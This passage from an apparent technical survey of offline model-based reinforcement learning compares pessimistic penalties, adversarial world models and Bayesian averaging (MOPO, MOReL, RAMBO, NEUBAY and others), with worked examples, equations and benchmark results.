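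A low prediction alone would not make the policy good, but the bound also limits how much the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ can lose. Write $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for the discounted sum of $u$ along the rollouts of $\pi$. Then, for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi,m^*)\ \ge\ \tilde J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi,m^*)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first inequality is the lower bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return. The third holds because the model can underestimate the return of $\pi$ by at most $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, and the behaviour policy is normally one of these.

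The theoretical penalty is very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so misplacing 1% of the probability gives a penalty of 0.99 at each step, almost the highest possible reward. Over a trajectory, the penalties add up to the original simulation-lemma bound. *Offline Learning for Planning* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020) points out that if the penalty exceeds the reward everywhere, the lower bound is negative while every true return is positive, and a policy that maximises that bound may do no better than chance.

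In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by hand and set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this $u$ has no theoretical guarantee. A network can predict a small standard deviation and still have a large error, so the assumption behind the lower bound can fail.

MOPO was tested on D4RL, a collection of offline benchmarks whose scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. It scored higher than MBPO, the same kind of algorithm without the penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets for simulated running and hopping robots. The exception was a hopping robot dataset that mixed medium and expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0, and plain imitation of the data 111.9. Several of the other differences were small relative to the variation between training runs.

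Two further tasks required behaviour that the data did not contain. In one, the data came from a robot that had learned to run, but the new reward was for jumping. The best recorded trajectory had a return of 1,809 under that reward, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 4,017 for MOPO. In the other, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead. MBPO almost completely failed, with a return of 14, while MOPO reached 2,531, slightly above the best recorded return of 2,312. So the policy can go beyond recorded behaviour despite the penalty, if the model generalises well enough.

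### MOReL: ending the rollout where knowledge ends

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the graded penalty with a sharp boundary. It classifies a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model misplaces at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability there, and as unknown otherwise. Known pairs keep the model's prediction and the ordinary reward. An unknown pair sends the rollout to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. If nobody recorded driving at full speed three metres behind the leader, a rollout that includes it enters HALT, even if the network predicts an excellent result.

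The amount this can cost depends on how soon the best policy needs something unknown. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward in absolute size, set $\kappa=R_{\max}$, and let $T_U$ be the first step at which the best policy enters an unknown pair in the real environment. With a large dataset and a good planner, the loss relative to the best policy is at most about

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T_U}\right].$$

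The fraction in front equals the full range of possible returns. With $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is at most 37% of that range if the best policy first reaches an unknown pair after 100 steps, and less than 1% if it does so after 500. If it reaches one immediately, the bound equals the full range and so excludes no possible loss.

A pair is labelled "unknown" when the method cannot guarantee that the model is accurate there. The model may still be accurate, and HALT then blocks a good route needlessly. Yu and colleagues argue that their graded penalty is more flexible because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Still, MOReL achieved the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, compared with five for the best earlier method.

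### Lowering the values directly

Both methods estimate the model's error and convert it into lost reward. Other methods apply pessimism directly to the learned *Q-value*, the expected return from taking an action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a model-free method from 2020, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. COMBO, from 2021, combines CQL with rollouts from a world model and lowers the Q-values of state-action pairs from those rollouts. COMBO doesn't need an explicit estimate of the model's error, but it can also lower the value of an unfamiliar action whose outcome the model predicts correctly.

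Park and Lee (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, instead make the Q-value a deliberately low summary of what happens in the rollouts. For a random return $X$, the *$\tau$-expectile* is the number $y$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\tau-\mathbf{1}(y>X)\right|\,(y-X)^2\right].$$

At $\tau=0.5$ the expectile is the ordinary average. A smaller $\tau$ gives returns below $y$ more weight than returns above it, which lowers the estimate. The method samples a network from the ensemble at each step of a ten-step rollout, so disagreement between the networks widens the spread of returns and lowers the expectile.

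The improvement was largest in mazes where a simulated four-legged robot gets a reward only at the goal. On two of the larger datasets, the lower-expectile method succeeded in 60.2% and 55.8% of attempts, compared with 4.0% and 3.6% for the next best model-based method. Part of this gain had little to do with the form of pessimism. Park and Lee also modified MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises uncertain value estimates. Reducing the weight of imagined rollouts in its value training from 95% to 25% raised its summed success rate over eight maze datasets from 14 to 213, out of a possible 800. Also changing the horizon and discount factor raised it to 285. The lower-expectile method scored 462.

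Its remaining failures show the limits of this kind of pessimism. In the medium mazes, some corridors lie very close together on either side of a wall, and every network in the ensemble predicted that the robot could pass through. Even a low estimate from these rollouts is too high, because none of them contains the collision. With the running and hopping robots, a policy that had been doing well sometimes dropped to a score near zero, mainly because the models predicted continued walking when the robot would have fallen. The method also needs to be told exactly which states end an episode. When it had to learn this from the data, the total for the mazes fell from 462 to 233.

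### Which policies the guarantee covers

Why should a planner that distrusts poorly recorded actions end up with a good one? For a single choice, the proof takes one line. Let $\hat\mu_i$ be the estimated value of action $i$, and suppose its true value $\mu_i$ lies within $b_i$ of the estimate. If the planner selects the action $j$ with the highest $\hat\mu_j-b_j$, then for any other action $i$,

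$$\mu_j\ \ge\ \hat\mu_j-b_j\ \ge\ \hat\mu_i-b_i\ \ge\ \mu_i-2b_i .$$

The chosen action is at most $2b_i$ worse than action $i$. If the dataset contains many cases of one good action, $b_i$ is small for that action, so the chosen action is nearly as good or better, however many other actions are barely recorded. Without the penalty, any of those barely recorded actions could have been chosen because its value was overestimated.

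Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this to sequences of decisions. They separate two sources of loss in a planner that simply maximises its estimates. One is the optimizer's curse, which arises here because the same data contain the errors and determine the policy. The other is uncertainty about the states and actions on the best policy's own path. Suppose that, with high probability, a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ exceeds the estimation error at every state, action and step $h$. Subtracting it removes the first source, and the total loss over $H$ steps is at most

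$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right],$$

where the expectation follows the best policy $\pi^*$ through the real environment. With a finite number of states and actions, their penalty comes down to a constant divided by $\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of times the pair occurs in the data at that step.

Earlier theory generally required the data to cover every policy, so that no policy could visit a state-action pair much more often than it appears in the dataset. Jin and colleagues require only that the data come from the environment in question. If the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trajectories. If they cover some other policy better, the same kind of argument gives a comparison with that policy instead.

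Counting visits is the strictest way to define coverage, since a missing pair then counts as not covered at all. Uehara and Sun proposed a measure that allows for generalisation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$C_\pi=\sup_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\left[D_{TV}(m,m^*)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi_b}}\left[D_{TV}(m,m^*)^2\right]},$$

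where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of candidate models, $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between their predictions and the true ones, and $d_\pi$ and $d_{\pi_b}$ are the frequencies with which policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy visit each pair. A small $C_\pi$ means that any candidate which is accurate on the data is also accurate where $\pi$ goes. Suppose every candidate has the same unknown probability in all situations. An error in that probability is then equally large everywhere, $C_\pi$ is 1, and the data cover even situations that nobody recorded. The conclusion is only as good as the assumption that the candidates include the true model.

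Uehara and Sun used this coefficient to argue that a planner which assumes the worst plausible model can compete with any policy the data cover. Chen and colleagues report errors in two lemmas of that analysis and give their own proof for a similar method.

### When pessimism is no better than optimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, showed that the case for pessimism depends on how one scores a method. They studied a single choice among $k$ actions, where action $i$ has $n_i$ recorded results, and considered every rule that picks the highest

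$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}} .$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic one, and $\alpha=0$ uses the estimates unchanged. The comparison uses each rule's *regret*, the average loss relative to the best action, in the worst possible environment. By this *minimax* standard, all three rules are optimal up to logarithmic factors, as long as $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction. Their regret is of the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of results for the action recorded least often.

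The car example suggests why worst-case performance cannot distinguish pessimistic rules from optimistic ones. The poorly recorded action is bad on one road and good on the other, so a rule that handles one road well does badly on the other. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable regret in every environment.

A pessimistic rule does well if the dataset contains many cases of at least one good action, whereas an optimistic rule needs many cases of all the actions worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. The first condition is usually easier to meet. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one result each, the bound on regret is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two actions, one of which has unlimited data,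 the guaranteed probability is only 50%. Simulations with varying numbers of actions followed the same pattern.

Xiao and colleagues also found a standard that favours pessimism. It divides the regret by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value when one already knows which action is best. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the other two can be arbitrarily worse. Jin and colleagues' bound is similar in that it is small exactly when the data are informative about the best policy. Pessimism is therefore a good choice if whoever produced the data often chose well. Physicians' treatment records probably meet this condition, but records of only poor choices may not.

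### Letting the model work against the policy

The penalty methods need an estimate of the model's error at each step. An adversarial method instead searches for the most damaging model that still fits the data. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}_\varepsilon} J(\pi,m),\qquad \mathcal{M}_\varepsilon=\left\{m:\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[D_{KL}(m_{\mathcal{D}}\,\|\,m)\right]\le\varepsilon\right\},$$

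where $m_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the maximum-likelihood fit and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the true environment belongs to $\mathcal{M}_\varepsilon$, the inner minimum is a lower bound on the policy's true return, as the penalised return is in MOPO.

For the car, suppose the fitted probability of braking is 0.2, so full speed is worth 74, slightly more than hanging back. If this is the only random event in the data and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the adversarial model can raise the probability to about 0.34. Full speed is then worth about 55, and the planner hangs back. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the average over the dataset, so the model can change its predictions much more in situations that are rare in the data. For a pair that is missing from the data, there is no limit, and only the network's tendency to generalise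 prevents it from predicting the worst.

RAMBO (Rigter et al., 2022) alternates between updating the policy to raise its return in the current model and updating the model to lower that return. A term in the model's objective keeps its predictions close to the maximum-likelihood fit. This model update is the reverse of reward-biased maximum likelihood, which makes favourable transitions more likely.

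Chen and colleagues argue that alternating updates ignore an asymmetry, because the worst model depends on the policy. If the policy takes a small step and treats the model as fixed, it overlooks how the worst model will change in response. They treat the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's reply into account. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, leads, and the model, with parameters $\phi$, follows. The policy moves in the direction

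$$\nabla_\theta J-\left(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\nabla^2_{\phi}\mathcal{L}\right)^{-1}\nabla_\phi J,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's objective, its return plus a weighted term for departing from the data. The first part is the ordinary policy update, and the second anticipates the model's reply. Their full method, ROMBRL, also adjusts the weight on the data term during training and takes that adjustment into account in the policy update. On the one dataset where they compared the variants, anticipating the model's reply helped only slightly, and most of the improvement came from including the changing weight.

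They also prove that, if $\mathcal{M}_\varepsilon$ contains the true environment, the loss relative to any policy $\pi$ is at most $2\sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$ plus a term for sampling error. Even with perfect coverage ($C_\pi=1$) and a discount factor of 0.99, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below $2.5\times10^{-7}$ for the bound to limit the loss to 10% of the highest possible return. The bound shows how the guarantee depends on coverage and $\varepsilon$, but it is weak at realistic horizons.

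Chen and colleagues tested the policies under conditions that differed from the training data. In 12 D4RL tasks, they added random noise to the state changes, with a standard deviation of 5% of each change. ROMBRL averaged 77.7, against 70.7 for MOBILE and 55.8 for RAMBO, and came first in seven tasks and second in four. Chen and colleagues also tested control of a tokamak, a device that confines plasma for nuclear fusion, using a learned simulator in which every transition is random. The three tasks were to make the plasma's density, its rotation and a measure of fusion efficiency follow targets from a real device in San Diego. Scores on these tasks are negative tracking errors, so values closer to zero are better.

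| Method | Nine D4RL tasks, no added noise | The same nine, with noise | Three tokamak tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 | −47.1 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 | −155.5 |
| COMBO | 89.3 | 72.2 | −73.6 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 | −167.6 |
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | −68.3 |

Without added noise, MOBILE's penalty does slightly better than ROMBRL's adversarial model, so ROMBRL's advantage is in coping with a changed environment, which is different from correcting overoptimism in the original one. Adversarial training does not guarantee this advantage, since RAMBO also uses it and its score fell by 20% under noise. In the tokamak tasks, CQL came second without using a world model. Each average comes from only three training runs, and RAMBO's tokamak results varied widely between them.

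### Penalties and randomness in the environment

An epistemic penalty addresses errors in the model, so it does not help a planner that misuses a correct model, such as the planner that searches for the best single trajectory and assumes the leader will speed up. If every network in an ensemble gives the correct probability of braking, the networks agree and the penalty is zero, so the planner still overestimates the value of driving at full speed. MOPO avoids this error by training its policy on the average over sampled outcomes, not through its penalty.

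MOPO's own penalty uses the standard deviation that the networks predict, which includes the randomness of the environment. In the car example, this does little to discourage plans that rely on luck. The leader brakes or speeds up regardless of what the follower does, so the next position is about equally uncertain whether the follower drives at full speed or hangs back. The penalty therefore lowers both scores by similar amounts, and the lucky trajectory still scores higher.

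In other situations, a variance penalty rules out good actions because of harmless noise. Suppose a smooth road always yields 70 metres, while a bumpy one yields 75 on average with a standard deviation of 10. A planner that subtracts one predicted standard deviation values the bumpy road at 65 and avoids it, however many runs are in the dataset. If it subtracts the standard error of the average instead, the penalty after 10,000 runs is only 0.1 metres, and the planner chooses the bumpy road. Angelotti and colleagues similarly criticise MOPO, arguing that predicted variance can be a reasonable estimate of model error in nearly deterministic environments like its benchmarks, but that a suitable $u$ is hard to find when the environment is random.

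A lower expectile has the same limitation. If the leader brakes one time in ten and the model predicts this probability exactly, full speed is worth 87 on average, but its 0.1-expectile is 35. The planner would therefore choose to hang back, which is worth 70, even with unlimited data. Someone who especially wants to avoid crashes might accept that choice, but it would then reflect an aversion to risky outcomes rather than doubt about the model.

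### Tuning the penalty on real robots

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) bases its penalty on epistemic uncertainty alone. Its world model, RWM-U, has five prediction heads that share one network for processing past observations. Each head outputs a mean and a variance for the next observation, and the penalty depends only on how much the five means differ. The training method, MOPO-PPO, subtracts this penalty from the reward and improves the policy on 100-step rollouts using PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

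Whether the robots could walk depended on the size of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but fell or collided in reality. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, the robots stood still or made small, ineffective movements. At $\lambda=1$, both the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1 walked stably. The failures at low $\lambda$ did not show up in the imagined reward, so finding the right value required tests outside the model.

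The composition of the data also mattered. On ANYmal D, the policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained in a simulator by ordinary trial and error scored 0.88. The offline method scored as follows when trained on different mixtures of data.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
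| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

Li and colleagues found that a moderate share of real data corrected differences between the simulator and the robot, but that failures increased with a larger share. They attribute this to a lack of risky behaviour in the real recordings. A model trained on few falls has little basis for predicting one. A penalty can keep the policy away from situations the data rarely cover, but it cannot supply the missing outcomes. It can also keep the policy away from unfamiliar actions that would have worked. This is one reason to consider alternatives such as Ni and colleagues' NEUBAY, which averages over plausible models and uses no penalty.

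## Averaging over plausible models instead of assuming the worst

A penalty for missing data treats an untried action much like one that the records show to be bad. In the car example, the planner lost 17 metres because of the penalty on the road where the leader seldom brakes. If the same car drives that road a hundred times, it loses as much each time without the planner ever detecting the loss.

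Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, deliberately produced this loss in a toy world. An agent moves on a plane, the data cover only a central diagonal band, and the high rewards lie to the upper right. A policy trained with MOPO's penalty never reached them. Their method, ORPO, first trains a helper policy with a bonus for uncertainty, so its rollouts go further from the data. It then gives those rollouts the usual penalised rewards and trains the final policy on them. This policy reached the high rewards, so part of the harm from MOPO's penalty came from keeping useful rollouts out of the training data. Results on the standard benchmarks were mixed. ORPO scored 72.8 to MOPO's 62.5 on one dataset for a running robot, but only 9.2 to MOPO's 31.7 on random data for a hopping robot.

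ORPO still produces a fixed policy, which does not learn once it is in use. The Bayesian alternative drops the penalty and relies on the policy to learn during deployment.

### Two objectives

As in adversarial training, a cautious planner with a set $\mathfrak{M}_{\mathcal{D}}$ of plausible models solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathfrak{M}_{\mathcal{D}}} J(\pi,m),$$

while a Bayesian planner solves

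$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim P_{\mathcal{D}}}\left[J(\pi,m)\right].$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the *posterior*, which gives the probability of each model after combining a prior belief with the data. For any policy, the average over a set of models is at least as high as the minimum, so the second objective is less pessimistic. With the right prior, its predictions are still correct on average, however many policies the planner compares, because it applies Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy to whole policies. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a realistic task, though, and approximating it can bring overoptimism back.

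The Bayesian objective also calls for a policy with memory. In a known environment, the best action depends only on the current state. If the environment could be any of several, the best action also depends on the results so far, which are evidence about which one it is. This decision problem is called an *epistemic POMDP*, and the hidden part of its state is the identity of the environment. A policy with memory can try an unfamiliar action, continue if it works and stop if it doesn't. Memory is of little use to the cautious planner, which evaluates a test using the model in which the test fails and so has no reason to run one.

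### A slot machine with one arm unseen

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. One arm paid out half the time, and every record in the dataset came from that arm. Each agent then got 100 pulls on the real machine. Predictions from an ensemble of models trained on the data differed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the familiar one, so an agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty pulled the familiar arm every time. An agent without a penalty tried the unseen arm for a while and then settled on the better one. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unseen arm was worse and clearly more when it was better.

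To illustrate the amounts involved, suppose the agent pulls the unseen arm ten times, then spends the remaining 90 pulls on that arm if it paid at least six times and on the familiar arm otherwise. The expected number of payouts is as follows.

| Chance that the unseen arm pays | Familiar arm only | Ten trials first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 46.0 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67.3 |
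| 0.9 | 50 | 89.9 |

The losses are small because the agent usually abandons a bad arm after ten pulls but keeps a good one for all 100. If every payout chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the rule earns 60.2 on average. An agent that knew the better arm from the start would average 62.5. The gain depends on having many pulls left, though. With only ten pulls in total, the agent would spend them all on the trial and average five payouts, the same as with the familiar arm.

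It also depends on the prior, which for the unseen arm comes only from the networks' design and starting weights. If every network in the ensemble happened to predict a low payout for that arm, the agent would have no reason to try it.

### How short rollouts cause overestimation

Removing the penalty from an existing method such as MOPO does not produce a working Bayesian agent, partly because of the length of the rollouts. Most methods keep rollouts short to limit compounding errors in the model. The rest of the return then has to come from a learned Q-value, which training adjusts with the update

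$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

Correcting one estimate with another is called *bootstrapping*. It works if the second estimate also gets corrected at some point. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that short rollouts break this condition. If every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts $k$ steps, some states may be unreachable by any policy before step $k$. These *edge-of-reach* states can appear as the next state $s'$ at the end of a rollout, but never as the state $s$ whose value the update corrects. If the network overestimates the value of such a state, the error spreads to the states that lead there, and the policy is trained to move towards it.

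They confirmed this in a simple environment where an agent moves around a plane. The dynamics were exact, and the only unusual feature was that rollouts stopped after 10 steps although a full episode had 30. The policy improved at first. Then the estimated values grew without limit, and the policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. Correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

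Sims and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the true dynamics on D4RL. A perfect model has no uncertainty to penalise, so all methods that penalise model uncertainty become identical in this test. The team compared this setup with the published results of MOBILE, one of the strongest such methods, and with their own method, RAVL. The scores here are averages over three datasets for each robot.

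| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | Any uncertainty penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

A perfect model made the penalty methods much worse on two of the three robots. Model exploitation can't explain this, since the model had no errors to exploit. It doesn't explain the runaway values with learned models either, because the rewards in the rollouts would have had to be around $10^8$, and they stayed below 10.

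The penalties evidently help for a reason their designers did not intend. Model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states both tend to occur far from the data, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages visits to those states. Some of pessimism's success on benchmarks is therefore evidence about errors in the value network, and only indirectly about errors in the world model. Sims and colleagues add that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and that both kinds of error may matter elsewhere.

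RAVL trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The networks disagree most about states they were never trained on, so the method is pessimistic mainly at the edge of reach. The other way to reduce the problem is to make the rollouts longer. After $H$ steps, the estimated return is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_j+\gamma^H Q(s_H,\pi(s_H)),$$

so a longer rollout gives more weight to predicted rewards and less to the final Q-value. Suppose that value is 20 too high and $\gamma=0.99$. The error adds 19 to the estimate after 5 steps, 10.5 after 64 steps and 0.1 after 512 steps. This pays off only if the predicted rewards remain accurate for that long.

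### NEUBAY

NEUBAY, the method Ni and colleagues built on this reasoning, fits an ensemble of 100 networks by maximum likelihood and treats them as 100 equally probable environments. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and the history that led to it, and uses one randomly drawn network throughout. If the network changed at every step, early results would not help predict later ones, and the policy could not learn to use its memory. The policy and its value estimate come from recurrent networks, which can carry information across an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

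NEUBAY uses disagreement among the ensemble's networks to decide when to end a rollout in the model, but never to lower a reward. It measures the disagreement on every recorded state-action pair, and by default ends a rollout when the disagreement exceeds the highest of these values. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts reached at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest ran for 256 to 1,000.

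Errors would normally make such long rollouts useless. NEUBAY limits these errors with *layer normalisation*, which rescales a network's internal features to a fixed length. With $k$ features and output weights $W$, the predicted state can change by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$ in one step and $H\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$ in $H$ steps. The predictions can still be wrong, but they can't grow exponentially. On one dataset for a running robot, predicted states diverged after about ten steps without normalisation and remained bounded with it.

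Stopping rollouts sooner lowered scores sharply. When the threshold was the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data instead of the maximum, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets for running and hopping robots fell from 80.1 to 45.1. At the 90th percentile it fell to 22.5, and on 16 datasets across all the benchmarks the score was at most 5. In these failures, the estimated Q-values were far above the returns the policies obtained. This is consistent with the edge-of-reach explanation, but the test is less clean than inserting correct values at 0.4% of states, because a lower threshold also narrows the range of situations in which the policy is trained.

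The contribution of memory is less clear. A version of NEUBAY that sees only the current state scored 75.8 on the same 12 datasets, not far below the full method's 80.1. On nine datasets from NeoRL, a benchmark with the same kinds of robot but narrower data, it scored slightly higher than the full method, with 66.8 against 64.7. Memory was essential only in the mazes. Without it, the average score over four mazes fell from 43.2 to 1.3. For the running and hopping robots, NEUBAY's scores are therefore mainly evidence that long rollouts help, and only weak evidence that testing actions at deployment does.

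### Where cautious methods remain better

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. A conservative method did better over each benchmark as a whole. For Adroit and AntMaze, the last column gives the best competitor that also uses a world model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
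| NeoRL running and hopping robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The benchmark results partly match the slot machine example. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 that mixed reasonable behaviour with fairly broad coverage. On the 15 datasets with reasonable but narrowly focused behaviour, it was among the best on only 3. There is less to gain from looking for better behaviour when the dataset already contains many decent examples, and narrow data gives the ensemble less information for predicting the alternatives.

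Penalties helped on some of the narrow datasets. On one hopping-robot dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, close to the best published score of 110.8. But the right penalty size varied by dataset, and heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets. A small penalty made almost no difference to the average score over the 12 D4RL datasets.

All these scores probably overstate what the methods would achieve with only a fixed dataset. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by running the finished policies in the real environment, which someone with only the dataset could not do. This is standard practice in the field, and they say the methods they compared were tuned this way too.

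Long rollouts can be combined with pessimism. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used rollouts of complete episodes with an uncertainty penalty and scored 87.6 on the same 12 D4RL datasets and 79.0 on the nine from NeoRL, well above NEUBAY on both. Its model predicts the state several steps ahead directly from a starting state and a sequence of actions. It feeds its own predictions back in only once per block of steps, so errors have fewer opportunities to compound. With an ordinary ensemble, MOPO's average on D4RL fell from 70.3 to 36.5 when its rollouts covered whole episodes. But its score on one hopping-robot dataset rose from 62.8 to 104.2, as one would expect if the model was good there and the short rollouts were the problem.

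Current evidence suggests that accurate long rollouts matter more on these benchmarks than whether a method uses a penalty or averages over plausible models. The argument for averaging is strongest when the dataset lacks good actions and the agent has time to look for them.

### Posterior sampling without memory

Some methods average over models but produce policies that cannot adapt. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PSPO, which generates transitions with models drawn from an ensemble and uses no uncertainty penalty. Its main objective allows a new draw at every step. This amounts to acting in a single model with averaged transition probabilities, so past results carry no information about future ones, and the policy depends only on the current state. On the slot machine, such a policy would compare the two arms' average predicted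 payouts and give no value to a test.

PSPO also weights its models in an unusual way. For each model $T$, it computes $F(T)$, the average squared difference between the current Q-values and the values that $T$ implies one step ahead. The weight of the model is then

$$P(T)\ \propto\ P_0(T)\,e^{-\beta F(T)},$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $\beta$ controls how strongly the differences count. A model therefore gains weight by agreeing with the current value estimates, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference it gains weight by predicting the data well. Suppose one model values full speed behind the leader at 87 and another at 35, while the current estimate is 90. The first model gains weight even if the leader really brakes half the time. The paper proves that, under a stability condition, the weights, values and policy settle into a unique combination that is mutually consistent. Consistency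 does not guarantee that the values are right.

A different term restrains the policy by penalizing departures from a reference policy, and each update can change the policy only by a limited amount. PSPO reports better results than existing methods on deterministic and random benchmarks, and describes its approach as free of pessimism. However, the term still acts partly like a pessimistic penalty, because it discourages unfamiliar actions whether or not the models disagree about them.

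### When learning resumes after deployment

Many policies trained offline now continue to learn once they are in use, so the offline stage also determines what they can discover later. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that pessimism can then prevent later improvement. If a policy gives an action a probability of one in 10,000 in some state, it will try that action about once in 10,000 visits, and further training may reduce the probability before the action has been tried enough to judge it. They recommend keeping promising but untested actions likely enough to be tried, and judging an offline method partly by how fast its policies improve afterwards.

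How much optimism to keep depends on whether the task stays the same. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several policies from the same data, ranging from one that maximised the predicted return to one that stayed where the model was most certain. After further training, the most optimistic policy was best when the online task had different dynamics and rewards, while the most pessimistic was best when the task was unchanged. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality.

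The paper's method, HiP3, keeps a pool of policies because it may be unclear in advance whether conditions have changed. At each step of deployment, a selection algorithm picks a policy using the current state and the rewards observed so far, and HiP3 then trains that policy further. HiP3 had the best average result on both unchanged and changed tasks. The agent can learn whether to be cautious or optimistic, but only by letting the more optimistic policies act in the real environment.

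### When a single failure is serious

A bad pull on the slot machine wastes one pull. Suppose a robot has 100 steps left and a familiar action that earns 0.5 per step. An untested action earns either 1 per step or nothing, with equal probability, and one trial reveals which. Trying it earns $0.5\times100+0.5\times49.5=74.75$ on average, compared with 50 for never trying it. If the trial destroys the robot in the bad case, the average falls to 50, so testing has no benefit even without counting the cost of the robot.

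A Bayesian planner can take this into account if its reward includes the damage and its models include the failure. It may still accept more risk than its owner would, because it maximizes only the average reward. A compromise is to average over only the worst part of the posterior. On the slot machine with equally likely payout chances, an agent that averages over the worst 70% of possibilities is roughly indifferent between the ten-trial rule and the familiar arm, and a more cautious agent would stay with the familiar arm. Ni and colleagues also argue in their position paper that an adaptive policy can stay risk-averse while learning from what it observes. For safety-critical uses, the NEUBAY paper suggests restoring the uncertainty penalty.

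Another difficulty in medicine is that the patients burdened by a test may not be the ones who benefit from it, and an average over all patients hides this difference.

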